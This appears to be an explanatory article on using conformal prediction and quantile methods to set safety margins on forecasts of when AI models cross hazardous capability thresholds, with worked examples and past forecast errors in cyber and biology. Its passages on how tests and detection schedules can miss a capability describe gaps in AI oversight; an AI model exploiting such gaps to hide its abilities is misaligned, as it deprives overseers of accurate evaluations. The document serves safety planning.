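# Setting safety margins on forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities with conformal and quantile methods

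## What a safety margin on a capability forecast is

A safety margin on a capability forecast is a length of time that an AI developer or regulator subtracts from the date on which it expects a model to become dangerous in some defined way. Safeguards against the danger should be ready by the earlier date. Developers can choose the margin by judgement. Forecasters can also use two statistical methods, conformal prediction and quantile regression, to calculate a margin from past forecast errors, with a stated chance that it will be large enough.

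Safeguards take time to build and test, so developers have to start before they can observe the dangerous capability, relying on a forecast of when it will appear. If the forecast date is too late, the developer will have a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs.

### Thresholds, and why testing alone is not enough

A hazardous capability threshold is a defined level of model ability at which stronger safeguards are required, usually under the developer's own safety policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve such policies and found capability thresholds in nine.

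In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biology when it can help a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create a known biological or chemical threat, and that help goes meaningfully beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cyber attack if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them with no human involved, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. A model at the High level needs its full safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

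On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical cyber threshold. The evaluations were a few days old, and the company had reached its conclusion the night before. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may be the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the threshold and described several weeks of delay to parts of its development and release. OpenAI released Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

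Developers still need forecasts even if they test every model and stop when one crosses the line, because a test detects a capability only once it exists. Here the pause came after the capability, and some work on Astra was evidently already under way with weaker controls than the company thought a Critical model needed. A test result cannot undo that. The delay was also short because it followed half a year of work on safeguards. OpenAI released its first model treated as High in cyber in February and reports strengthening its cyber safeguards with every launch since. The company gave no figure for its whole lead time, the time needed to put safeguards in place after deciding to do so, but a developer starting from nothing should expect a longer one. OpenAI mentions no forecast of the crossing in either announcement.

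### Forecast, margin and warning date

Suppose a developer forecasts that some model will first reach a given threshold in March 2028, the forecast crossing date. The developer subtracts a margin of ten months and gets a warning date of May 2027. With a lead time of four months, work on the safeguards has to begin in January 2027. Now suppose the crossing happens in September 2027.

| Month | Event |
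|---|---|
| January 2027 | Work on safeguards begins |
| May 2027 | Warning date; safeguards should be ready |
| September 2027 | Actual crossing date |
| March 2028 | Forecast crossing date |

The lateness of a forecast is the forecast crossing date minus the actual crossing date, in months. It is positive when the capability arrives earlier than forecast and negative when it arrives later. Here the lateness was six months and the margin was ten, so the safeguards had been ready for four months when the model appeared. If the crossing had come in March 2027, the lateness would have been twelve months and the safeguards would have been ready two months too late.

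So the margin fails exactly when the lateness exceeds it. Choosing a margin means estimating how late the next forecast might be, and the natural evidence is how late earlier forecasts were.

### A margin from five past errors

Suppose the developer knows the outcomes of five earlier forecasts, and their lateness was −2, 1, 3, 6 and 10 months (invented figures). Statisticians call this error record a calibration set. A quantile is a value with a chosen share of the numbers at or below it. Four of these five numbers are at or below 6, so 6 is the 80% quantile.

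A six-month margin has only a 67% chance of being enough for the next forecast, not the four in five that the past errors might suggest. If nothing distinguishes the next error from the other five in advance, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the six, from smallest to largest. It exceeds six months if it is the largest or second largest, which has a chance of two in six.

A ten-month margin fails only if the new error is the largest of the six, counting the five past errors. The chance of that is one in six, or about 17%. This is the miss rate, written alpha, which is the share of crossings that the developer allows to come before the warning date. The coverage is the probability that the crossing does not come before the warning date, here about 83%. Five errors cannot support a finite margin with higher coverage. The same counting leads to a rank formula for records of any length.

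Setting a bound at a particular rank among past errors is the core of split conformal prediction. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) traces the wider family of methods to work by Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their research group in the 1990s. Split conformal prediction is attractive because it assumes little about the errors. The example did not require them to follow a bell curve, or require knowing how often very large errors occur. Statisticians call such a guarantee distribution-free because it holds whatever the shape of the error distribution.

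The 83% figure depends on the six errors being exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them into any order would not change their joint probability. Bellotti and Zhao point out that this is weaker than the usual textbook assumption that the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, but it is still a strong assumption for AI forecasts. Suppose the five past errors, from oldest to newest, were −2, 1, 3, 6 and 10 months. Each forecast was later, relative to the actual date, than the one before. This trend suggests that the next error has more than a one-in-six chance of exceeding ten months. The arithmetic still gives 83%, but that figure is no longer believable because the order of the errors carries information about the next one. Most of the difficulty in applying the method to AI comes from failures of exchangeability like this.

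A conformal margin is based on the forecaster's past errors rather than their stated confidence. If the forecaster tends to be overconfident, those errors are large, and so is the margin. A simpler approach is to ask forecasters for a range they are 90% sure of and plan for its early end, but stated confidence and actual coverage can differ a good deal. *QuantSightBench* (2026) tested AI models as forecasters of numerical quantities by asking for 90% intervals and checking how many of the true values fell inside. The best model's intervals contained only 79.1% of them. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same companies, so the gap may shrink.

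### Why only one side of the error matters

A forecast can miss in either direction, but one error is more dangerous than the other. If the capability arrives after the forecast date, the developer has put safeguards in place earlier than it needed to. If it arrives well before, a hazardous model exists without adequate protection. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked and revised, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) judge that being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability is substantially worse than building evaluation infrastructure too soon. They therefore recommend that security policies assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.

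They also give the case against, which deserves some weight. Money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones. Premature regulation can favour large incumbents over startups and hamper the defensive use of AI tools. And the argument that one kind of error is worse than the other can, taken to extremes, justify almost any amount of precaution. This last objection is a good one against a vague instruction to be careful, but it has less force against a margin with a stated miss rate, because the miss rate determines the size of the margin. A developer that accepts a 10% miss rate subtracts as many months as that rate requires and no more, though somebody still has to defend the choice of 10%. Bellotti and Zhao note that a conformal set at 100% confidence has to contain every possible value, so demanding complete certainty about a crossing date would be useless because the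 warning date would always be today.

An ordinary two-sided 90% interval leaves out 5% of outcomes at each end. A warning date needs only the early end, so the developer can let the full 10% fall before that date and get a shorter margin for the same miss rate. Someone who uses the early end of a valid two-sided 90% interval as the warning date has 95% coverage, perhaps without noticing.

A close parallel is *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025), in which an algorithm predicts an aircraft's state a short time ahead and scores it against known safe and unsafe states. The algorithm alerts the pilot when the score passes a limit, which the researchers set by rank so that the alarm misses at most a chosen share of unsafe cases. As here, a miss is a failure to warn. However, a flight-test programme can generate unsafe states, in simulation or in the air, far more readily than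 anyone can collect examples of AI systems crossing hazardous thresholds.

### Forecast error, weak tests and gaps between tests

People use the word "margin" for several safety distances around a threshold, and a developer may need all of them at once. The margin described so far allows for error in the forecast date. A second allows for the possibility that the model can do more than the test showed. A third, better called a buffer, allows for the time between scheduled tests, when a model that was safely below the threshold can cross it.

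Suppose a cyber test is scored from 0 to 100 and the threshold is a true ability of 60. The testers suspect that a determined attacker could get five more points out of the model than they did, so they deduct five. They test every three months and new versions gain about two points a month, so they deduct another six. The alarm should then go off at a measured score of 49. Neither deduction involves a forecast of when the threshold will be crossed. If the developer also predicts that its models will reach a true 60 in March 2028, that prediction needs its own margin, in months, in case progress is faster than it expects.

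Tests can understate what a model is able to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the worst behaviour that testers find as typically only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws, but a perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds what the test requires. Scores can also overstate ability. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sets conservative threshold scores in its template safety policy because simple benchmarks are only approximate proxies for risky capabilities. This is a buffer in the strict sense, since its size comes from judgement.

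Some formal research has studied the gaps between tests. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a quantitative model of dangerous capabilities over time to examine how testing can give early warning of approaching risks. They ask how soon a developer would notice that a model is near or past the threshold, which even a perfect forecast of the crossing date would not settle. Detection is a separate problem from forecast accuracy, so testing more often would not improve a bad forecast.

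A delay in detecting the crossing makes a late forecast look less late than it was. Suppose, in the timeline above, that the model crossed in September 2027 but no test showed it until December. The developer would then record the forecast as three months late when it was actually six months late. An error record full of such entries produces margins that are too short, and the developer can't detect the problem from the calculation.

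### How far practice has got

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a conformal margin on the forecast date of a hazardous capability. The nearest work forecasts other quantities. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) puts conformal bands around predictions of validation loss, a measure of a model's error on data held out of training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses quantile regression to estimate the ordinary benchmark scores that models can reach with a given amount of computing power.

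Bryant and Liu face a small version of the same problem, predicting large training runs from smaller ones. They sort their runs by size, fit a formula to the smallest 40%, predict the rest and record the errors. They then move the cut upwards in steps of 5% and repeat. The errors therefore come from predicting beyond the fitted data. Bryant and Liu also explain why it isn't enough to refit the formula to many random resamples of the runs and report how much the predictions vary. That spread shows only how uncertain the fit is. If the formula is systematically wrong, every refit can be wrong in the same direction and the spread can still be small. A forecaster of crossing dates who varies the inputs to a single model of AI progress runs the same risk.

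Elsewhere in AI, researchers apply such guarantees to single outputs. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) concerns rules for when a language model should answer and when it should hold back, with a limit on the expected risk of the answers it gives. That work can draw on plenty of example questions with known answers, but there are few known crossings of hazardous thresholds and few dated forecasts of them. One such forecast is on the prediction platform Metaculus, where *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed…* (2025) opened in June 2025 and showed an estimate of 16 October 2027 for a threshold concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Only three people had contributed to it, and it predicted when the company would report a crossing, which could be well after the crossing itself.

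Sarma and colleagues see a similar shortage in forecasts of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. No such system existed when they wrote, so nobody could score forecasts of its arrival date. Hazardous capability thresholds are more promising because they come in several levels and fields, and models have begun to cross them. The record is still short, but it can grow.

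To set a margin, a developer first has to decide what event to forecast and what counts as a crossing. It then collects past forecasts, measures how late they were and computes a margin from those errors. The margin has to grow with the forecast horizon, because a forecast three years ahead needs more room than one for next spring. The developer also has to test whether past errors still predict the next one, adjust the margin if the errors have drifted, and choose a coverage level it can defend. It needs to complete these steps before it can compare the margin with the buffers in company safety policies and the EU's code of practice, and judge how far to rely on it.

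## Deciding what to forecast and what counts as a crossing

Two people can record forecast errors that differ by several months for the same model, because one dates the crossing to the end of training and the other to the company's announcement. A developer therefore has to decide what it is forecasting before it records any errors. It also needs to know how it will recognise a crossing, which forecasting method it will use and how long its safeguards take to build.

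### Dates, compute and test scores

A forecast can be a calendar date, an amount of computing power or a test score. Dates suit people building safeguards, because their lead times are measured in months. Compute suits a developer planning its next training run, because the developer chooses the size of that run. Scores suit testers, who observe them directly, though most tests become too easy within a few years.

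Forecasters who measure progress in compute usually use effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines a model as having K times the effective compute of a baseline if it does as well on the relevant tasks as the baseline would if trained with K times the compute. Anthropic had no such measure for gains made after training, such as those from better prompting, so it measured them in calendar time. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has since replaced that document.

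Converting a compute error into months requires a growth rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold. Multiplying these gives 10- to 30-fold annual growth in effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses tenfold, which it describes as the lower end of published estimates.

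If the threshold needs K times less effective compute than forecast, and effective compute grows G-fold a year, the crossing comes 12 × log K / log G months early. Suppose a developer forecasts that the threshold needs 30 times today's effective compute and that effective compute will grow tenfold a year. It would then forecast a crossing in 17.7 months. The table shows what happens if either number is wrong.

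| Effective compute needed | Growth per year | Crossing after | Lateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 times today's | 10-fold | 17.7 months | 0 |
| 10 times today's | 10-fold | 12.0 months | 5.7 months |
| 30 times today's | 30-fold | 12.0 months | 5.7 months |
| 10 times today's | 30-fold | 8.1 months | 9.6 months |

With 30-fold growth, the compute forecast can be exactly right while the date is still almost six months late. A margin calculated from compute errors alone would not cover that error. A developer that wants a warning date should measure its errors in months, even if it forecasts in compute.

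Effective compute also probably does not have a single growth rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold and attributes 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to changes whose benefit depends on how much compute a developer uses. The measured rate also depends on which older model is used for comparison. A rate estimated on small models may therefore be wrong for the largest ones, which are the most likely to cross a threshold.

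Test scores convert to time less evenly because they tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at both ends and quickly in the middle. If underlying ability rises steadily, going from 90% to 95% on such a curve takes nearly twice as long as going from 50% to 60%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoid this problem by placing many benchmarks on one scale, on which the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. At that rate, an error of 0.2 units equals about 4.4 months of progress, or between 3.6 and 5.3 months across their 95% confidence interval for the rate.

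Converting that scale to effective compute is much less certain. Ho and colleagues' average estimate of how ability rises with compute implies that effective compute grows 26-fold a year, but the growth rates implied by the three Llama model families behind that average range from about 16-fold to nearly 100-fold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the family with the highest rate but had no strong reason to exclude it.

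### Whose model, and on what day

A government preparing for a new kind of cyber attack cares about the first model anywhere that can carry it out, while a developer deciding when to strengthen its own security cares about the first such model it builds itself. The release of the first such model that anyone can download is a separate event, because users can remove its safeguards with further training. Anthropic warned in its 2025 policy that developers might be unable to show that safeguards still work once a model's weights are public. A warning date for that release is mainly useful to people who can prepare defences outside the model, such as software maintainers.

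These events can be months apart. In late 2025, the ten best models, from several companies, were within about 0.2 units of each other on the scale that Ho and colleagues built. From this, they estimated that the leading labs were probably a few months apart. A gap that long could use up much of a safety margin, so a developer should keep forecast errors for its own models separate from those for the whole industry.

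Forecasts for single developers also need adjusting before they are used to predict the first crossing by any developer, because the first crossing comes earlier on average than a typical developer's. Suppose two developers are each equally likely to cross at any point in 2028, independently of each other. The average crossing date for each is the start of July, but the average date of the earlier crossing is the start of May. With more developers, it moves earlier still.

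The developer then has to choose which date counts as the crossing. OpenAI's Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold while still in development, weeks before its release. The danger begins when the capable version of the model exists, so the best practical choice is the date the tested version finished training. Outsiders often know only the release date, and if they use it, they will understate how late forecasts were.

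### A test that stands for the threshold

Nobody can directly observe whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses this example to explain why developers test something related that they can measure, such as whether the model helps people pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. The substitute they choose determines what the forecast predicts.

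*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes the usual options. Developers can compare a new model with an older one they already consider safe. They can test for a bottleneck skill, one that experts think novices lack and would need to cause serious harm. Or they can simulate much of an attack with harmless materials and compare how well people do with and without the model.

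Simulations come closest to the real danger but take a long time. Bottleneck tests are quicker, but if the experts picked the wrong bottleneck, a model can fail the test and still help an attacker in some other way. A model may also pass while the attacker still lacks the materials or facilities. Passing a quick test that the developer can repeat on every model is probably the better event to forecast. The Frontier Model Forum notes that simulations can help set the pass mark for bottleneck tests.

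A pass mark means little unless the developer also fixes how much effort testers put into raising the model's score. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) measured a score of about 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a software engineering test, using simple agent software (the code that lets a model use tools and work in steps). The best public result with the same model was 62.2%. If the pass mark were 50%, only the second result would have counted as a crossing.

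A usable definition of a crossing might be the first time a model from any developer completes 60% of a fixed, private set of tasks, with its safety training removed, the best publicly known agent software and a set budget per task. METR's template policy has developers publish two scores for each threshold. One is an early warning score, below which they are confident that a model has not reached the threshold. The other is their best estimate of what a model at the threshold would score. Reaching the best-estimate score is the better event to use for a record of forecast errors, because the early warning score already includes a buffer, and adding a safety margin would count some of the same uncertainty twice.

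Some crossings will still have no clear date. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. A long trial in a real laboratory, which the company supported, also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

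In a case like this, the developer can record two dates, one for the first model in which it could not rule out the capability and one for the first model that clearly had it. The earlier date gives a larger lateness and so a longer margin. It is also when some companies act. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company has to apply stronger safeguards when it has not shown that a model is far enough below a threshold. An outsider who takes an announcement of these safeguards as proof of a crossing may record a forecast as later than it was.

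### Ruling a capability out

Tests give only a lower bound on ability, since a failure shows only that the model failed that time, with those prompts and tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore concludes that safeguards have to allow for an uncertain amount of ability beyond what a model has demonstrated. But to determine when a crossing happened, the developer also needs evidence that earlier models had not crossed the threshold.

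If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the 95% upper limit on the success rate after n failures in a row. After 100 such failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3%. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30.

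Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn this reasoning into a formal test in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. The tester chooses a success rate that would be unsafe and assumes that the model succeeds at least that often. The tester can conclude that the true rate is lower only if the model succeeds too few times for that assumption to be plausible. The burden of proof is therefore on whoever claims that the model is safe. The table shows how many trials it takes to conclude, at 95% confidence, that a success rate is below 1%.

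| Result | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| No successes, one capability | 299 |
| One success, one capability | 473 |
| No successes, ten capabilities with 95% confidence in all ten conclusions | 528 for each |

The last row uses the Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive for testing several capabilities at once. It divides the permitted 5% error among the ten tests. They also give a sequential version, in which the tester updates the evidence after every trial and stops once it is strong enough either way. This needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. When they applied their methods to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered for the policy claims attached to them.

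Even 299 trials can be too few. If the true success rate is 0.5%, half the limit, the model will fail all 299 only about 22% of the time. The rest of the time, at least one success will prevent the tester from correctly claiming that the rate is below the limit.

The formula also depends on what counts as a trial. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) includes an audit of zero and near-zero results that AI developers reported. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task. Google counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts worked. Neither number can simply replace n in the formula, and a reported 0% supports no limit if the number of trials isn't given. The audit covered one early document from each developer, so it doesn't show how common these problems are.

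A low limit may still not be reassuring, because an attacker who can try a task 100 times, with a 1% chance each time, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Measuring very rare successes also takes an impractical number of trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), written at a security company, compares harmful-output rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the odds that the true rate is the higher one fall only to 0.77 times what they were.

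Choosing better tasks can help more than running extra trials. Suppose a dangerous model would pass a task 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. A single failure then makes the odds of danger nine times smaller. By Kaur's calculation, a test like the 520-prompt one would need about 4,400 prompts to reduce the odds as much. This is a reason to choose tasks that any dangerous model should be able to pass, such as the prerequisite tasks in METR's template. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and evaluators would have to justify the rates they use for a real task.

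Trials with human participants have the same difficulty. A study may find no significant difference between people with and without an AI model because it had too few participants. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. Researchers who find no difference should test whether the effect lies within limits they set in advance. The UK AI Security Institute argues that confidence in any claim that a model lacks a capability should fall as test results approach the threshold.

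### How long a crossing can go unnoticed

Bova and colleagues model how a crossing can go unnoticed. They place dangers on a scale from 0 to 10 and give each level a test sensitivity, the rate at which tests detect danger at that level. They estimate an AI system's danger as the highest level that any test detects. If sensitivity is a constant k, the chance of missing a system x levels above the threshold is e^(−kx).

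In the worked cases, the threshold is at level 5 and models become one level more dangerous at each time step. A test suite that is equally sensitive at every level detects the crossing after half a step on average. A suite with a quarter of that sensitivity takes 1.5 steps on average and misses the crossing altogether just under 10% of the time. If testing becomes sparse above level 6, the weaker suite misses the crossing 40% of the time. If the threshold itself is higher, where testing is already sparse, both suites miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

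The numbers are invented and the model leaves out false alarms, but it gives developers a practical reason to write tests for dangers beyond the threshold before any AI system can pass them. It also suggests a correction to the error record. If a time step is three months and the delay is 1.5 steps, the developer should add four and a half months to the lateness it calculated from the detection date.

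### Choosing a forecasting method and freezing it

A safety margin applies only to the forecasting method whose errors were used to set it. The simplest method extrapolates a trend in time. Pimpale and colleagues fit a straight line to the general ability of the best models against their release dates, then an S-shaped curve from general ability to the score on a particular test. The forecast crossing date is when the combined curve reaches the threshold score. In backtests, this two-step method had a typical error of about 8 percentage points when they measured general ability by a composite of benchmarks, compared with 12.5 points for predicting the score directly from the date. The method needs only public information, but it assumes that the drivers of progress will continue at the same pace.

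Extrapolating from compute means estimating how much is needed to reach the threshold and, separately, when a developer will have it. To estimate the amount, the developer tests models of different sizes, fits a curve of performance against training compute and reads off where the curve reaches the threshold. METR asks developers for this kind of estimate in its template. A developer can then turn the amount into a date using its own training schedule, while an outsider has to assume a growth rate, as in the example of 30 times today's compute. Developers no longer publish training compute for most leading models. The measure that Pimpale and colleagues used also left out later training and the compute a model uses while answering, so a model that gains a lot from either could cross earlier than such a forecast implies.

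Experts can consider things that no curve includes, such as a planned data centre or a new training technique. In a typical exercise, each expert gives the dates by which they think a crossing is 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the organiser combines the answers. The result depends on the method of combination. If three experts give January 2028, January 2029 and January 2033 as their 50% dates, the median is January 2029 and the mean is January 2030. Anthropic's 2025 policy required informal forecasts of how much test results would improve, through further training and better use of the model, before the next round of testing. Such forecasts can enter an error record only if they include a prediction whose error can be measured.

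The developer has to fix its forecasting method before counting the errors. If it tries ten methods on past data and keeps the one with the smallest errors, some of that method's success will be luck, so its next error will tend to be larger than its past errors and the margin will be too short. A developer that wants to compare methods should choose one using one set of forecasts and calculate the margin from another set.

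The developer can still use new data after freezing a method. It can refit a curve every quarter, provided it fixed the type of curve, the rule for including models and the refitting schedule beforehand. For a panel, it should fix the question, how it recruits experts and the rule for combining their answers. The method can be biased, since the margin will include any consistent lateness in its forecasts.

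### How long safeguards take to build

The published evidence on lead time is thin, and most of it comes from Anthropic. The company reports that it set out its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, in September 2023 and activated it 20 months later, in May 2025. The work included classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, limits on how fast data can leave the company's network, and systems that require two people to authorise an action, according to Anthropic's report on the activation.

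Twenty months is only a rough measure of lead time. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* mentions teams already developing ASL-3 controls before the activation, but the company has not published how long the work would have taken if rushed. OpenAI's half-year of cyber safeguards before Astra looks much shorter, but it also reflects what one company did, not the shortest time possible. A developer could reasonably plan for twenty months until it has timed its own work.

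Some safeguards have no known lead time. RAND's SL5 security standard is meant to stop the most capable state hackers when a target is their top priority. Anthropic quotes RAND's judgement that this standard is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. No safety margin on a forecast can ensure that such a safeguard is ready in time if nobody knows how to build it.

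Different safeguards can also have different deadlines. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, once a model required security against theft, the company had to have that security in place before training further models as capable. Protection against misuse was not required until release. A developer with rules like these needs a separate schedule for each safeguard, worked back from its deadline.

The lead time also determines how far ahead the developer has to forecast. In the earlier example, where the forecast crossing date was March 2028, a lead time of 20 months instead of four would have moved the start of work from January 2027 to September 2025. The developer would have needed the forecast at least two and a half years before the predicted crossing.

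## Collecting past forecasts and measuring their errors

Once a developer has defined the event and frozen its forecasting method, it can start recording past errors. Each entry needs a threshold, the date of the forecast, the predicted crossing date, and the date a model actually crossed the threshold. Few published forecasts come in that form. Most forecasters predict a score on a given date, or the probability that an event will happen by that date, so someone has to convert their forecasts into crossing dates before the errors can be measured in months.

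### Converting scores and probabilities into months

The best score any model has achieved on a benchmark can't fall. So a forecaster whose median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 is 62% is giving even odds that some model will reach 62% by then, which makes the end of 2025 the forecast crossing date for a 62% threshold. To find the lateness, the developer compares that date with the date a model first reached 62%.

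The website AI Digest, for example, surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their forecasts with the results a year later. On Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, the best score was 35% when people made their forecasts. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, and the actual score was 82%. If scores rose steadily through the year, a model passed 62% in late July, so the forecast was about five months late. If scores followed an S-shaped curve, it was nearly six months late. The same arithmetic gives rough estimates of the timing error for the other benchmarks.

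| Benchmark | Score at time of forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual score | Lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 5 to 6 months |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | about 3 months |
| RE-Bench (AI research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | under 1 month |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | under 1 month |
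| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | about −3 months |

The last row is negative because no model had reached 88% by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on 5 February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on 7 April. A commenter on *Claude Mythos system card preview* called the increase a huge discontinuous jump.

Forecasts that give the probability of an event by a deadline are less useful. The median respondent to the same survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high by the end of 2025, and OpenAI did. Someone who gives 30% by December has a median date after December, so the forecast was late by an unknown number of months. The respondents also gave 60% and 65% to rises from low to medium in the ratings for cyber attack and model autonomy. Both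 rises happened, and neither forecast is evidence of lateness.

### Forecasts of hazardous capabilities

The largest recorded error in forecasting a hazardous capability is in biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They estimated when a language model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert thought such a model would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%.

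*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent did not expect a model to match the best team until after 2030. But when the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the comparison, OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The forecast was at least 56 months late, counting to the start of 2030. The respondents had answered only months earlier, so a good part of the error probably came from not knowing how capable models already were. A developer that tests its own models should make less of this kind of error.

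In cyber, Pimpale and colleagues forecast in February 2025 that the best publicly known agents would reach 90% on Cybench in December 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates to February 2026, scored 100%, so the forecast date was ten months too late. Their 95% interval ran from April 2026, eight months before the forecast date, to April 2029, 28 months after it. Agents passed 90% before the interval began.

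Models have also exceeded the recent trend in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined several cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the straight line that models had followed since early 2025. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Someone extrapolating that line would have predicted these capability levels too late by about the same amounts, but Epoch AI drew the line after the fact, so these gaps can't be recorded as forecast errors.

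Forecasters made the opposite mistake about a laboratory trial. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, some with the internet alone and some with language models as well. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast among 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists was that 27% of the people with language models would complete all three tasks. In the trial, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone.

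Those percentages represent about four and five people, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit, but it could hardly have missed a success rate of 27%, or about twenty people. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected a repeat of the trial to show 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If these new forecasts are right, their original forecasts placed the 27% level more than four years too early.

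Two forecasts about the same danger were each wrong by more than four years, in opposite directions. The virology test measures whether a model gives good written answers, while the trial measured what beginners could do at a lab bench with a model's help. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns help to novices, which is closer to the trial. A developer that forecasts scores on a written test should record those errors separately from errors in forecasting trial results. OpenAI's change of rating, like an announcement of stronger safeguards, is a poor substitute for either a test score or a trial result.

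### Forecasts of ordinary benchmarks

The best-known early case is a set of forecasts for MATH, a collection of competition problems. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group paid professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score on MATH each June until 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters expected 12.7% in June 2022 and just over 50% in June 2025. A new result of 50.3% came out on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecast fell due.

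One large jump crossed both thresholds at once, so 50% was reached about three years earlier than forecast, while the forecast date for 12.7% was exactly right. If the result had come out a day later, the best score on the due date would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have looked too high. A one-day delay can therefore change the sign of an error measured in percentage points, but it would barely have changed the error in months for the 50% threshold.

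In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of more recent forecasts, including his own for the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel. The table also includes the other two forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues.

| Forecast | Forecast crossing | Known crossing | Lateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues: 90% on SWE-bench Verified | March 2026 | April 2026 | −1 month |
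| Pimpale and colleagues: human expert level on RE-Bench | December 2026 | By end of 2025 | At least 12 months |
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath | End of 2026 | By end of 2025 | At least 12 months |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | End of 2026 | By end of 2025 | At least 12 months |
| Most forecasters: AI completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time | End of 2026 | April 2026 | About 8 months |
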